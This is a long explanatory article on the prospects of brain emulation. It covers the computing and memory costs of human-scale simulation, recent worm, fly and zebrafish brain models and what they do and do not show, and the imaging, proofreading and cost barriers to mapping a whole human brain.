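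Neuromorphic chips, whose design borrows from neurons, are generally event-driven. The largest system the survey mentions, Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take 75 such machines to hold as many neurons as a human brain, but more than 1,300 to hold 170 trillion synapses.

### Memory and communication

Before a computer can update a synapse, it has to fetch the synapse's state from memory. If this state takes 16 bytes, as the memo assumes, reading 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second means moving 27 exabytes (27 billion gigabytes) every second. An H100, an Nvidia chip that many AI companies have used, can read about 3 terabytes a second. It would take 9 million H100s to read the data fast enough, but only about 209,000 to do the arithmetic.

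The figure of 209,000 is larger than an H100's advertised speed would suggest. Much of that speed comes from tensor cores, circuits that multiply large, dense blocks of numbers. Language models use them heavily, but a brain model can make little use of them because each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the human brain with xAI's Colossus, whose first version had 100,000 H100s and a theoretical speed of over $10^{20}$ FLOP/s. According to the memo, that speed relies on the tensor cores. Without them, the same chips reach $6.7 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP/s at ordinary single precision, about half of what the five-compartment model needs.

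Event-driven updating removes most of the traffic. If neurons fire once a second on average and each event moves 64 bytes, the synapses need about 11 petabytes a second. The reads are scattered across memory, so a chip might reach only 10% to 30% of its normal speed, and handling the traffic would then take 12,000 to 36,000 chips. That is far fewer than 9 million, but the traffic would triple if neurons fired three times a second.

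The program also has to keep every synapse in memory, whether or not it is active. At 16 bytes each, the synapses fill 2.7 petabytes. Long-term plasticity raises this to about 5 petabytes, and storing some of the numbers less precisely reduces it to about 3.5. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so even 3 petabytes would fill 37,500 of them.

The memo gives a range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips, with 20,000 as its central estimate. Only the top figure keeps all the synapses. The lower ones assume that the modeller can delete the weakest synapses and store just 1 or 2 petabytes. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works without them, and weak synapses might matter a lot collectively even if each one does little, so 40,000 is the safer number for now. These are rough calculations made with the help of Claude, a language model, and nobody has tested them on a running emulation.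 Chips with more memory would reduce the number of chips needed, but the model would still take up the same number of petabytes.

Memory and communication have long improved more slowly than processing speed. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has increased about threefold every two years, while memory speed has increased only 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. The American supercomputer El Capitan does arithmetic about 42,400 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004 but has only 540 times as much memory.

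The links between chips matter because a neuron on one chip may send signals to neurons on thousands of others. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the patch of cortex under one square millimetre can produce a billion synaptic events per second. (GPUs are chips, like the H100, that can do many calculations at once.) Each message is tiny, which makes sending it over a network inefficient. The human-scale simulation in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) sent messages that averaged 357 bytes, while supercomputer links typically need several thousand bytes per message to approach full speed.

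Feng and colleagues got around part of this problem by using the brain's signal delays. A spike takes time to travel along an axon, so the program doesn't have to deliver it at once. In their model, the average delay was about 76 time steps. The program used that time to bundle messages going the same way and send them while the processors worked on something else. In tests on parts of the model, this made the simulation 59% to 262% faster than it was with standard communication routines.

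The full simulation ran at 24.44 × $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, about 1% of the theoretical peak of the computers it used. Adding more computers brings diminishing returns. When Feng and colleagues simulated half a brain, the program ran on 9,216 computers at 93% efficiency relative to their smallest run. On 18,432 computers, efficiency fell to 71% because there was no longer enough computation to keep the computers busy while they exchanged data.

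### The largest simulations so far

In 2005, the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network with more neurons than a human brain. He used 27 ordinary processors, and simulating one second of activity took 50 days. Fudan University's Digital Brain took about two minutes to simulate one second in 2024, but it had only a twentieth as many synapses as Izhikevich's network.

A 2025 simulation of a mouse's cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku used more detailed compartment models of neurons. Each of Fugaku's computers handled about 60 neurons, while each GPU in the Digital Brain handled about 6 million. The two machines aren't directly comparable, but the gap gives some idea of how much computing power compartment models need.

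| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Speed against real time | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | Almost 1,000 trillion | Point | 27 processors | About 1/4,300,000 | Random, following statistics of mammalian brains |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | 14,012 GPUs | 1/120 | Brain scans, with random connections between individual neurons |
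| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Compartment | 145,728 computers of Fugaku | About 1/32 | Statistics of mouse cell types and connections |
| Golosio and colleagues, macaque vision, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Point | 32 GPUs | About 1/15 | Statistics of connections between 32 areas |
| Golosio and colleagues, projection | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Point | JUPITER | Not run | Random |
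| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | 18,432 computers of LineShine | Not reported | Brain scans, with random connections between individual neurons |

Golosio and colleagues concluded that JUPITER, a supercomputer at the Jülich research centre in Germany, could hold 20 billion neurons, slightly more than the human cerebral cortex has. This is an estimate, because they did not run a network of that size. They ran random networks of up to about 230 million neurons on up to 1,024 GPUs of a different machine, Leonardo in Italy. For larger networks, they had four processes each build its share as if thousands of others were building the rest. This shows how much memory the network needs and how long it takes to build, but not how fast it would run.

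CerebroSim is the largest simulation in the table that both has as many neurons as a human brain and uses a human brain scan. It ran on 11.2 million processor cores of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Computation took about 48 minutes, but Feng and colleagues don't report how much simulated time that covered, so readers can't tell from the paper how close CerebroSim comes to real time.

The model starts from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which shows the brain in small blocks called voxels. Feng and colleagues divided the cortex into 18,432 voxels and the rest of the brain into 1,536, then assigned neurons to each voxel in proportion to its grey matter. A cortical voxel has about 870,000 neurons on average. They based the connections between voxels on diffusion imaging, a kind of MRI that tracks water moving along bundles of nerve fibres. The scan gives the probability that a connection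 from one voxel leads to another, but it can't show which neurons connect.

The neurons are integrate-and-fire units that receive random background spikes. Feng and colleagues left plasticity out because they think too little is known to set its parameters across a whole brain. To illustrate the results, they plot spikes from 5,638 neurons in four voxels, in a "normal" version of the model and in one meant to resemble epilepsy. Neurons in the epilepsy version fire more irregularly, as they intended. But they don't compare the spikes with recordings from a person, and they acknowledge that the output of such simulations doesn't yet match the signals that brain scanners measure.

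### Can a random seed store a memory?

One of CerebroSim's methods uses less memory by not storing synapses. A computer generates "random" numbers with a formula that always gives the same sequence when it starts from the same number, called a seed. When a neuron fires, the program combines the neuron's identity with a few other numbers to make a seed. It uses the seed to generate the list of neurons that receive the spike, along with the strength and delay of each connection. It then delivers the spike, discards the list, and generates the same list again the next time the neuron fires.

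In 2005, Izhikevich also regenerated synapses instead of storing them, because no computer he had could have stored them all. James Knight and Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex later adapted the method for GPUs and called it "procedural connectivity". Feng and colleagues tested their version on 0.78% of the brain's regions, using 144 computers. A more compact index of the connections reduced memory use to 65% of the original, and regenerating the synapses reduced it to 21.8%. They don't say whether they regenerated synapses in the full-scale run.

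The method works because Feng and colleagues drew the individual connections at random from probabilities instead of measuring them, so the probabilities and the seed fully determine the wiring. A real brain's wiring also depends on what the person has learned, which a short seed can't encode. The LessWrong memo estimates that describing one synapse takes about 100 bits, so describing a whole brain takes $1.7 \times 10^{16}$ bits, or about 2 petabytes. A 64-bit seed can produce at most $2^{64}$ different networks, so almost none of the possible brains correspond to one. A longer seed could cover more of them, but a seed that could cover them all would be about as long as the description itself and would save no storage.

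Learning after the simulation starts causes a similar problem. Regeneration alone works only for synapses that never change, and Feng and colleagues claim the saving only for those. A program could still regenerate the original wiring and keep a separate list of the synapses that learning has altered. If 1% of 100 trillion synapses had changed, the list would have a trillion entries, which is manageable. But the list would grow as the model learned, and after a lifetime of experience it might include nearly every synapse.

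A simulation of a human-level mind that doesn't have to match a particular person's could, in principle, start from compact rules for brain development and a random seed. The human genome fits in less than a gigabyte, so a newborn's brain must come largely from such rules, together with chance and the conditions of its development. But nobody knows the rules well enough to write them down, and a newborn needs years of learning to become an adult. CerebroSim has no plasticity, so it couldn't learn even if its initial wiring were right.

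### Simulations the size of a brain

More biological detail doesn't make up for missing wiring, as the Blue Brain Project found. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, started the project in 2005 to build detailed models of rodent cortex. A recent version has 4.2 million compartment neurons of 60 shapes, with 14.2 billion synapses. No complete wiring map of that tissue existed, so the modellers placed neurons in a virtual block of cortex and connected them wherever their branches came close enough. They then removed connections until the density of connections matched experimental measurements.

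The model produced realistic spontaneous activity and reproduced some experiments in which researchers had switched off chosen neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that some of the data used to test the model came from other parts of the cortex, and that a good match doesn't show that the mechanism is right, because differently built circuits can behave alike. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the wiring is realistic only in a statistical sense.

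Markram said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. He led the campaign for the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013. The following year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing its priorities and management. The project changed its leadership and turned mainly to shared data, software and computing facilities. It ended in 2023, after spending about €600 million, without simulating a human brain.

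Nowotny distinguishes brain-sized simulations from simulations of the brain itself. The human-scale models in the table are the first kind. They show that a supercomputer can move spikes between 86 billion simple neurons, which is impressive because the hardware is poorly suited to that task. But even with a computer a thousand times as fast, Feng and colleagues still wouldn't know which of the 870,000 neurons in one voxel connect to which neurons in the next.

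## Has any animal's brain been emulated?

Nobody has emulated an animal's brain, not even that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has just 302 neurons and whose wiring biologists published in 1986. Small animals are the best place to test the hypothesis that people can copy a brain from a complete list of its parts and connections without understanding the whole, because if the hypothesis is true, it should hold for a worm.

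Modellers need a wiring map and recordings of what the neurons do, ideally from the same animal. The table shows how far work on both had progressed by September 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Work on mice is much further behind.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most complete recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Complete, for several animals | About half the neurons, roughly twice a second |
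| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Images of whole brains, but no fully proofread map | About 80% of the neurons, once a second |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000, or 166,000 with the nerve cord | Complete | Whole brain, 28 times a second, but without separating every neuron |

None of these recordings is fast enough to show individual spikes across a whole brain.

### Two models of a worm

John White and his colleagues took about 15 years to map the worm's nervous system by tracing neurons with coloured pens on printed microscope images. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells. The map combines parts of five animals. Worms are built very similarly, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that as many as 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

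OpenWorm, an open-science collaboration that began around 2011, tries to simulate the worm from its parts. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's aim as understanding how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. A 2018 overview, also titled *OpenWorm*, reports that the project had connected its neuron model to a simulated body that moves through fluid or gel. The simulated worm can make basic crawling movements, but it can't follow a smell to food, seek out a comfortable temperature or learn. In the 2018 version, signals travelled only from the neurons to the body, so the worm couldn't sense its own movements.

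OpenWorm's main problem was a lack of data. Biologists had measured the electrical behaviour of only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the modellers had to guess how the others behaved from similar channels in other species.

BAAIWorm, a simulated worm that Mengdi Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, feeds information from the body back to the neurons. It has 136 neurons, each divided into compartments less than two micrometres long, and a body with 96 muscles. It zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does. The team checked its neuron models against electrical recordings from five neurons and assigned parameters to the rest by functional group. The team then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between neurons resembled those in recordings of real worms.

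BAAIWorm covers only 45% of the worm's neurons, so it isn't a whole-brain model. The fitted synapses are a bigger problem. Many different sets of synaptic strengths could produce similar correlations, and nobody knows whether the model's set matches the worm's. The synapses also stay fixed after fitting, so the model can't learn, as a real worm does, to approach a smell it has met together with food.

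Better wiring maps wouldn't solve this. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in living worms and recorded which other neurons responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, and the signals often didn't follow the routes expected from the wiring. One reason is that neurons release neuropeptides, which can carry signals between cells that share no synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes neuropeptides.

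Some researchers ignore the worm's wiring and train neural networks to predict its brain activity from recent brain activity. One group pooled recordings from 284 worms and could predict up to about 20 seconds ahead. It estimated that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even that network would be a simulation rather than an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, because its internal mechanisms need not match the worm's.

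### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The most convincing model of a whole brain so far is of a fruit fly's. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, took 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses from FlyWire, a wiring map of one female fly's brain. They made every neuron a leaky integrate-and-fire unit:

$$T\,\frac{dv_i}{dt} = g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}}), \qquad \tau\,\frac{dg_i}{dt} = -g_i$$

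Here $v_i$ is the voltage of neuron $i$, and $g_i$ is the combined effect of the spikes it has recently received, which fades within a few milliseconds. When neuron $j$ fires, $g_i$ jumps by

$$w_{ji} = s_j \, n_{ji} \, W_{\text{syn}}$$

where $n_{ji}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$. The sign $s_j$ is +1 if $j$ excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them. To find the sign, the team used software that predicts from microscope images which neurotransmitter each synapse releases. If more than half of a neuron's synapses seemed to release GABA or glutamate, they treated the whole neuron as inhibitory. They treated all the others as excitatory, including neurons that release dopamine or serotonin.

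The model's only free parameter is $W_{\text{syn}}$, the strength of a single synapse, which is the same everywhere in the brain. The team set it to 0.275 millivolts so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a feeding muscle's motor neuron to about 80% of its maximum rate. With that value and the model's time constants, a resting neuron fires only if spikes arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses at nearly the same moment.

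In the largest test, the team used light to activate 106 types of neuron in live flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the fly lifted its proboscis (the tube it feeds through). The model had predicted that 11 types would cause this, and 10 did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did, so 101 of the 106 predictions (95%) were correct. Always predicting "no movement" would have scored 87%, because most types don't move the proboscis, but it would have missed all 14 types that do. The model found 10 of them.

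Researchers had associated a group of taste neurons called Ir94e with attraction to low concentrations of salt, but in the model these neurons suppressed feeding. When the team activated them in live flies, they suppressed the response to weak sugar but not to strong sugar, as the model had predicted.

Grooming was a more independent test, because the team had set $W_{\text{syn}}$ using the feeding circuit. Two groups of sensory neurons in the antenna connect to the same grooming neuron, through 103 and 78 synapses respectively. In the model, only the first group activated it strongly, although the synapse counts alone would lead one to expect both to activate it. Calcium imaging of live flies confirmed the prediction. The second group probably also excites neurons that inhibit the grooming neuron, but nobody has yet tested that explanation in a fly.

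Overall, 91% of 164 predictions agreed with experiments, or 84% excluding the large proboscis test. The wiring mattered. Sugar activated the motor neuron in every simulation with the correct connection weights, but in only 1 of 100 when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the weights.

These successes cover a small part of what the brain does. Even the strongest sugar signal made 455 of the 127,400 neurons fire, fewer than 0.4%. The rest stayed silent because neurons in the model never fire without input. The model therefore handles inhibition badly, since inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. Each trial lasted only one second, and no synapse changed strength.

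The model has some of the properties of an emulation described in the 2025 survey, since it includes 91% of the neurons and uses measured wiring and spikes. But it treats every neuron as a single unit, distinguishes only between excitatory and inhibitory ones, and has no plasticity or neuromodulation. It can't learn, get hungry or move legs, so it isn't what most people mean by an emulated fly.

### Fitting the missing numbers to a task

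In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modeled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system from partial wiring maps. They inferred from gene activity which connections excite and which inhibit. They didn't know how strong the synapses were or how quickly each neuron responded, so they learned these values by training the model. Neurons of the same type shared the same values, which kept the number of parameters small.

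The model was trained to estimate the direction and speed of motion at each point in clips from an animated film. A second network computed these estimates from the activity of some of the model's neurons. After training, many of the model's neurons behaved like their counterparts in real flies. For example, the model's versions of the cells that detect motion in a fly became sensitive to direction.

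This is better evidence than good performance on the task alone, because the training rewarded correct motion estimates and not realistic neurons. The match also depended strongly on the right wiring and signs. But the method needs a task that the circuit plausibly evolved to perform. Detecting motion is an obvious choice for part of the visual system, but it's much harder to name a single task for a whole brain.

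### Predicting a zebrafish's brain activity

Larval zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can watch most of the brain at once. ZAPBench, a benchmark from 2025, uses two hours of recordings of about 70,000 neurons in one fish as it responded to sights such as moving patterns and flashes. Modellers train their models on part of the recording and then predict activity in the rest, including activity in one situation that was left out of the training data.

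One network that worked directly from raw video of the brain did better than other methods when given only a short stretch of past activity. Its advantage mostly disappeared with a longer stretch, and predicting far ahead remained difficult for every method. Training it first on data from two other fish didn't help. The network has no body and doesn't model how sights become neural activity, so it wouldn't be an emulation even if its predictions were perfect.

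ZAPBench could become more useful for emulation once researchers finish mapping the same fish's wiring. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected that map within about a year. The map would let modellers test whether knowing a brain's wiring improves predictions of its activity, which is hard to do when the wiring and activity data come from different animals.

In one small case, knowing how neurons are wired has already helped predict their activity. Ashwin Vishwanathan and colleagues reconstructed about 3,000 neurons from one fish's brainstem and used the wiring to build a very simple model of how the fish holds its eyes still. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish.

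### A worm's brain in a fly's body

A lifelike animal on a screen is much weaker evidence than any of these tests. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) showed this by connecting a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly. The fly walked realistically, although worms have no legs and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons in total.

The body has 148 sensors that report the angles and movements of its parts. The team mixed their readings at random and fed them into the worm's 82 sensory neurons. At the other end, an artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's legs. In simplified form:

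$$r(t+1) = f\big(W r(t) + U s(t)\big), \qquad a(t) = D_\theta\big(r(t)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the activity of the worm's neurons, $s$ the sensor readings and $a$ the leg commands. The worm's wiring $W$ and the random mixing $U$ stay fixed. Training changes only $\theta$, the parameters of the decoder $D$. The team used reinforcement learning, rewarding the decoder for reproducing the leg movements of real flies.

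Walking repeats the same cycle, so the sensor readings rise and fall with every step. The worm's neurons scramble these readings, but their activity still carries information about where the fly is in its stride. The decoder has to learn which leg movements go with which pattern of activity. The patterns don't have to resemble anything that happens in a real fly or worm. Engineers use the same method in "reservoir computing", where they leave a network's connections fixed, often at random values, and train only the part that reads its activity.

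Brunton and colleagues claim that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well, but they didn't test one. The reviewers at the journal eLife asked them to, and one pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm's wiring might help to produce a walking rhythm. Another suspected that the same method would be harder to apply to behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight. These objections are reasonable, but realistic walking still doesn't show that the brain model is right.

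The same reviewer asked how the team could have known that the model was meaningless if they hadn't built it that way. Several controls would help:

- Replace the brain model with a random network of the same size and train the decoder again.
- Shuffle the connectome, keeping the same set of connection strengths but changing which neurons they join.
- Replace the brain model with a simple oscillator, or connect the sensors directly to the decoder.
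- Silence particular neurons and check whether the behaviour changes as it does in live animals.

If the fly walks equally well in the first three cases, its walking is no evidence for the connectome. The last control is the most demanding, because a decoder trained only to imitate healthy walking can't be expected to fail in the right way. In BAAIWorm, removing synapses or gap junctions did disrupt the worm's movement. But removing connections stops almost any network from working, so shuffling them would have been a better test.

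### Is there an uploaded fly?

Early in 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and released a video of a simulated fly moving around a virtual world. It combined a visual model based on Lappalainen and colleagues' work, a spiking model based on FlyWire, and a published model of a fly's body with 87 joints. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the company also used reinforcement learning to join the parts and make the fly walk.

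Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist who worked on the visual model, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Eon hadn't published the details, so he couldn't tell whether its model was more accurate than a random network. FlyWire also maps only the brain, and the motor neurons for a fly's legs are in its nerve cord, so something other than FlyWire's measured connections must link the brain model to the legs.

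Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* says the underlying brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That matches the proboscis test result, but the overall figure was 91%, and neither number measures walking. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the brain model and co-wrote the 2025 survey, is now Eon's head of engineering. He told The Transmitter that it was fair to say the fly isn't a full copy, and that he would prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

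The same questions apply to demonstrations from 2026 in which a fly connectome is used to play a video game or steer a rover. Flies have no neurons for pressing buttons or turning wheels, so someone has to match neural activity to commands or train a network to do it. A game with a few buttons is also much easier to control than 42 leg actuators. A good score is evidence only that the training worked, unless a shuffled connectome scores worse after the same training.

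Newer maps make it easier to connect brain and body accurately. Researchers have now mapped the brain and nerve cord together in both male and female flies. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* explains that earlier maps were cut off from the body. But modellers still have to identify which muscle or sensor belongs to each of thousands of neurons.

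### What a wiring map leaves out

A complete map can still lack the information needed to run a model. For instance, the number of synapses between two neurons is only a rough guide to how strongly one affects the other, because that also depends on how much transmitter each synapse releases and how the receiving cell responds.

Even whether a connection excites or inhibits can be uncertain. Glutamate excites some neurons in a fly and inhibits others, depending on their receptors, and FlyWire's images don't show the receptors. Shiu and colleagues assumed that glutamate always inhibits. When they assumed instead that it always excites, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false alarm rate in the proboscis test rose from 1% to 16%. The brain presumably has both kinds of glutamate connection, but nobody can yet say which are which across the whole brain.

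Gap junctions are also missing from FlyWire, because its images aren't detailed enough to show them. Neuromodulators are even harder to model, since they change what a circuit does without changing its wiring. A hungry fly extends its proboscis to sugar more readily than a full one, but the model doesn't account for hunger. A neuron type called Usnea is important for feeding in live flies but seemed unimportant in the model. The team suspected that Usnea uses neuropeptides. Cells need a particular gene to process neuropeptides, and when the team reduced its activity in only the Usnea neurons, the flies behaved as if those neurons had been silenced.

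Plasticity is the most serious omission for anyone who wants to copy intelligence. A map shows which synapses exist, but not the rules by which they strengthen, weaken or disappear. Real flies remember the outcomes of fights, and males court less after females have rejected them. None of the worm or fly brain models described here can form such memories. To add this ability, modellers would need recordings of synapses changing during learning, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial dataset of this kind for zebrafish.

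Some of the missing information could come from experiments that activate or silence neurons and measure the effect on others. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the wiring map to choose which pairs of neurons to test. A fly's 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion ordered pairs, far too many to test. Only about 0.01% of those pairs share a synapse, which leaves around 2 million. Testing only these is enough if neurons without a synapse between them rarely affect each other directly. Randi's experiments suggest that this assumption often fails in worms, and nobody knows how badly it would fail in flies.

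Experimenters can also do this for one cell type at a time. Benjamin Cowley and colleagues silenced 23 types of visual neuron in male flies during courtship, and recorded how the flies' movements and songs changed. They trained a network on this behaviour, switching off the matching unit whenever a type was silenced in the fly. The activity of the network's units then showed a correlation of about 35% with that of real neurons, although the training included no neural recordings. The network is far from a copy of the fly's brain, but training it on silenced flies constrains its internal activity in a way that imitating normal behaviour doesn't.

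### How close are small-animal emulations?

Zanichelli and colleagues think that researchers could build validated emulations of small animals if they collected wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual animals. An ordinary modern computer is powerful enough to run an emulation of a worm, so computing power isn't the obstacle. The team argues that a single well-funded effort could answer many of the open questions about worms. One group has proposed activating every neuron in turn to work out how each responds to its inputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments.

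Biologists have had the worm's wiring for forty years and still can't reproduce most of its behaviour. This is a warning, but a weaker one than it seems, because nobody could activate a worm's neurons with light until 2005, large-scale recording came later, and no institution has ever been responsible for collecting all the data a model needs.

The two sides agree in part, since the 2025 survey also describes inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem, and none of the models rated in it scored highly on every property considered. The two sides disagree mainly about how much remains to be measured. If neurons of the same type behave alike, experimenters could measure each type once and apply the results to the whole brain. The visual model supports this approach, since shared values for each cell type were enough to reproduce much of what its neurons do. But if individual synapses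 differ in important ways that images don't show, or if neuropeptides constantly change how circuits work, a few measurements per type won't be enough.

Some models already predict what a particular circuit in a fly will do, and they will probably improve quickly. A simulated worm or fly that learns from experience as the real animal does seems considerably further off, because modellers would need to know the rules of plasticity as well as the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues hope to use small animals to learn how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, and then apply what they learn to mammals, whose brains are too large for anyone to record every neuron.

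## Can a human brain be scanned in enough detail?

Existing microscopes can image brain tissue finely enough to trace its synapses, but one of the fastest would need about 190,000 years to image a whole human brain. Software would do the tracing, and people would then have to correct its mistakes, which has so far cost far more than the imaging. The scanned brain would also have to be dead, and nobody can record what every neuron does in a living one.

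### From tissue to wiring map

Technicians preserve an animal's brain by pumping chemicals through it as the animal dies. They then take the brain out and cut it into pieces small enough for chemicals to soak through, which also lets several microscopes share the work. Slabs about 1 millimetre thick have worked reliably, but cutting them cleanly gets harder as brains get bigger.

For electron microscopy, technicians stain the tissue with osmium or another heavy metal, which makes the cell membranes stand out. Some laboratories cut each slab into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and image them one by one. Others image the surface of a block, remove a layer as thin as 5 nanometres with an ion beam, and image the new surface. A human brain is about 93 millimetres tall, so cutting it into 30-nanometre sections would produce about 3 million of them.

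Tracing the neurons through these images is called segmentation. An axon 1 millimetre long passes through 50,000 images if they are 20 nanometres apart. A program that followed the axon correctly from one image to the next 99.99% of the time would still make about five mistakes. Each mistake may break one neuron into pieces (a split) or join two neurons (a merge), and a merge gives one cell the other's synapses.

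According to Schons, proofreaders take 20 to 30 minutes to correct these errors in a fruit fly neuron, but a mouse neuron, which has more and longer branches, can take 40 hours or more.

### Electron microscopes and expansion microscopy

The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, so researchers generally want voxels 10 to 20 nanometres across. An ordinary light microscope can't distinguish details less than about 250 nanometres apart. Expansion microscopy gets around this limit by enlarging the tissue. Technicians embed it in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue's molecules apart.

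In 2025, Tavakoli and colleagues published a method called LICONN that expands tissue about 16-fold in each direction. Details 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart, far enough for a light microscope to distinguish them. The table uses figures from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| | Multi-beam electron microscopy | LICONN |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Under 10 nanometres within a section; depth depends on section thickness, often 30 to 50 nanometres | About 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth |
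| Sustained speed | 100 to 200 million voxels a second | About 17 million voxels a second |
| Equipment | $0.5 million to $10 million for an advanced instrument | A standard light microscope |
| Molecules | Very few | Chosen proteins, in the same images as the wiring |
| Largest sample | About 1 cubic millimetre | About 0.001 cubic millimetres |

The difference in speed is smaller by volume of tissue than by number of voxels, because LICONN's voxels are bigger. By volume, the electron microscope is only about five times as fast, and a laboratory could buy many light microscopes for the price of one multi-beam machine. One much faster light microscope has imaged whole expanded mouse brains in 24 hours per colour, but its resolution was far too coarse to trace every neuron. Nobody has yet combined that speed with LICONN's resolution.

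LICONN's biggest advantage is that it can show molecules. Tavakoli and colleagues labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones, which would supply some of the information missing from the fly's wiring map. Another group has imaged more than 20 proteins in a single specimen, but Schons warns that modellers might need hundreds.

Expanding tissue 16-fold in each direction also increases its volume about 4,100 times, so a human brain of 1.2 litres would become nearly 5,000 litres of gel. The tissue can swell unevenly, and results vary from batch to batch. Zanichelli and colleagues say nobody has tried the method at anything close to the scale of a human brain.

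X-rays are another possibility, because they pass through much thicker tissue. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of X-ray facilities in Asia and Australia, has reached a scanning rate of 1 cubic millimetre a minute. At that rate, scanning a human brain would take a little over two years. But its target resolution is 300 nanometres, six times the width of the thinnest axons, and it has no plans to resolve synapses.

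### From a mouse to a human

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, and each cubic millimetre contains $10^{15}$ voxels 10 nanometres across:

$$1.2 \times 10^{6} \times 10^{15} = 1.2 \times 10^{21} \text{ voxels}$$

The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones. They can scan 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but they average 100 to 200 million when sample changes and downtime are included. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of these machines, running day and night at 200 million voxels a second, would image a mouse's brain in about four years. A human brain is 2,400 times as large, so they would need about 9,500 years to image one.

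Imaging a human brain in ten years would take 19,000 microscopes at the higher rate or 38,000 at the lower one. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000, which is within that range. But these numbers may be too low. The same researchers say elsewhere that imaging a mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 microscopes, which is about two and a half to three times as much machine time as in their other calculation.

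At 2 bytes per voxel, the images of a human brain would fill 2.4 zettabytes, or 2.4 billion terabytes. Scanning the brain over ten years would produce about 7.6 terabytes a second. One method has compressed electron microscope images by up to 128 times without making the neurons harder to trace, which would reduce the total to about 19 exabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues think existing technology can largely handle the data rates. The finished wiring map would need only about 2 petabytes by the LessWrong memo's estimate, so a project could delete most of the images once proofreaders had finished with them.

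The largest piece of human brain imaged at this resolution is about 1 cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, which surgeons removed while treating a patient for epilepsy. Zanichelli and colleagues give its share of the brain as 0.00007% in one place and 0.000001% in another. In a brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres, the share would be about 0.00008%, so the first figure is about right (it fits a slightly larger brain) and the second is about 80 times too small.

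Those images took up 1.4 petabytes. Software identified about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses, but the original 2024 release included only 104 proofread cells, each of which had taken an expert more than 3.5 hours. At that rate, proofreading the brain's 86 billion neurons would take 150 million people a year of full-time work. The real figure would probably be higher, because the sample was only 0.17 millimetres thick and proofreaders couldn't follow axons beyond its edges.

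### Cost per neuron

The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent projects on larval zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, mapping the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. At $1 per neuron, it would cost $86 billion, which is a lot for a scientific project but less than large technology companies now spend on data centres in a year.

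In their short summary, Zanichelli and colleagues project that the cost per neuron will fall to about $1 by 2030. The cost took almost forty years to fall 165-fold, halving about every five years, and it would have to halve about every nine months to meet that projection.

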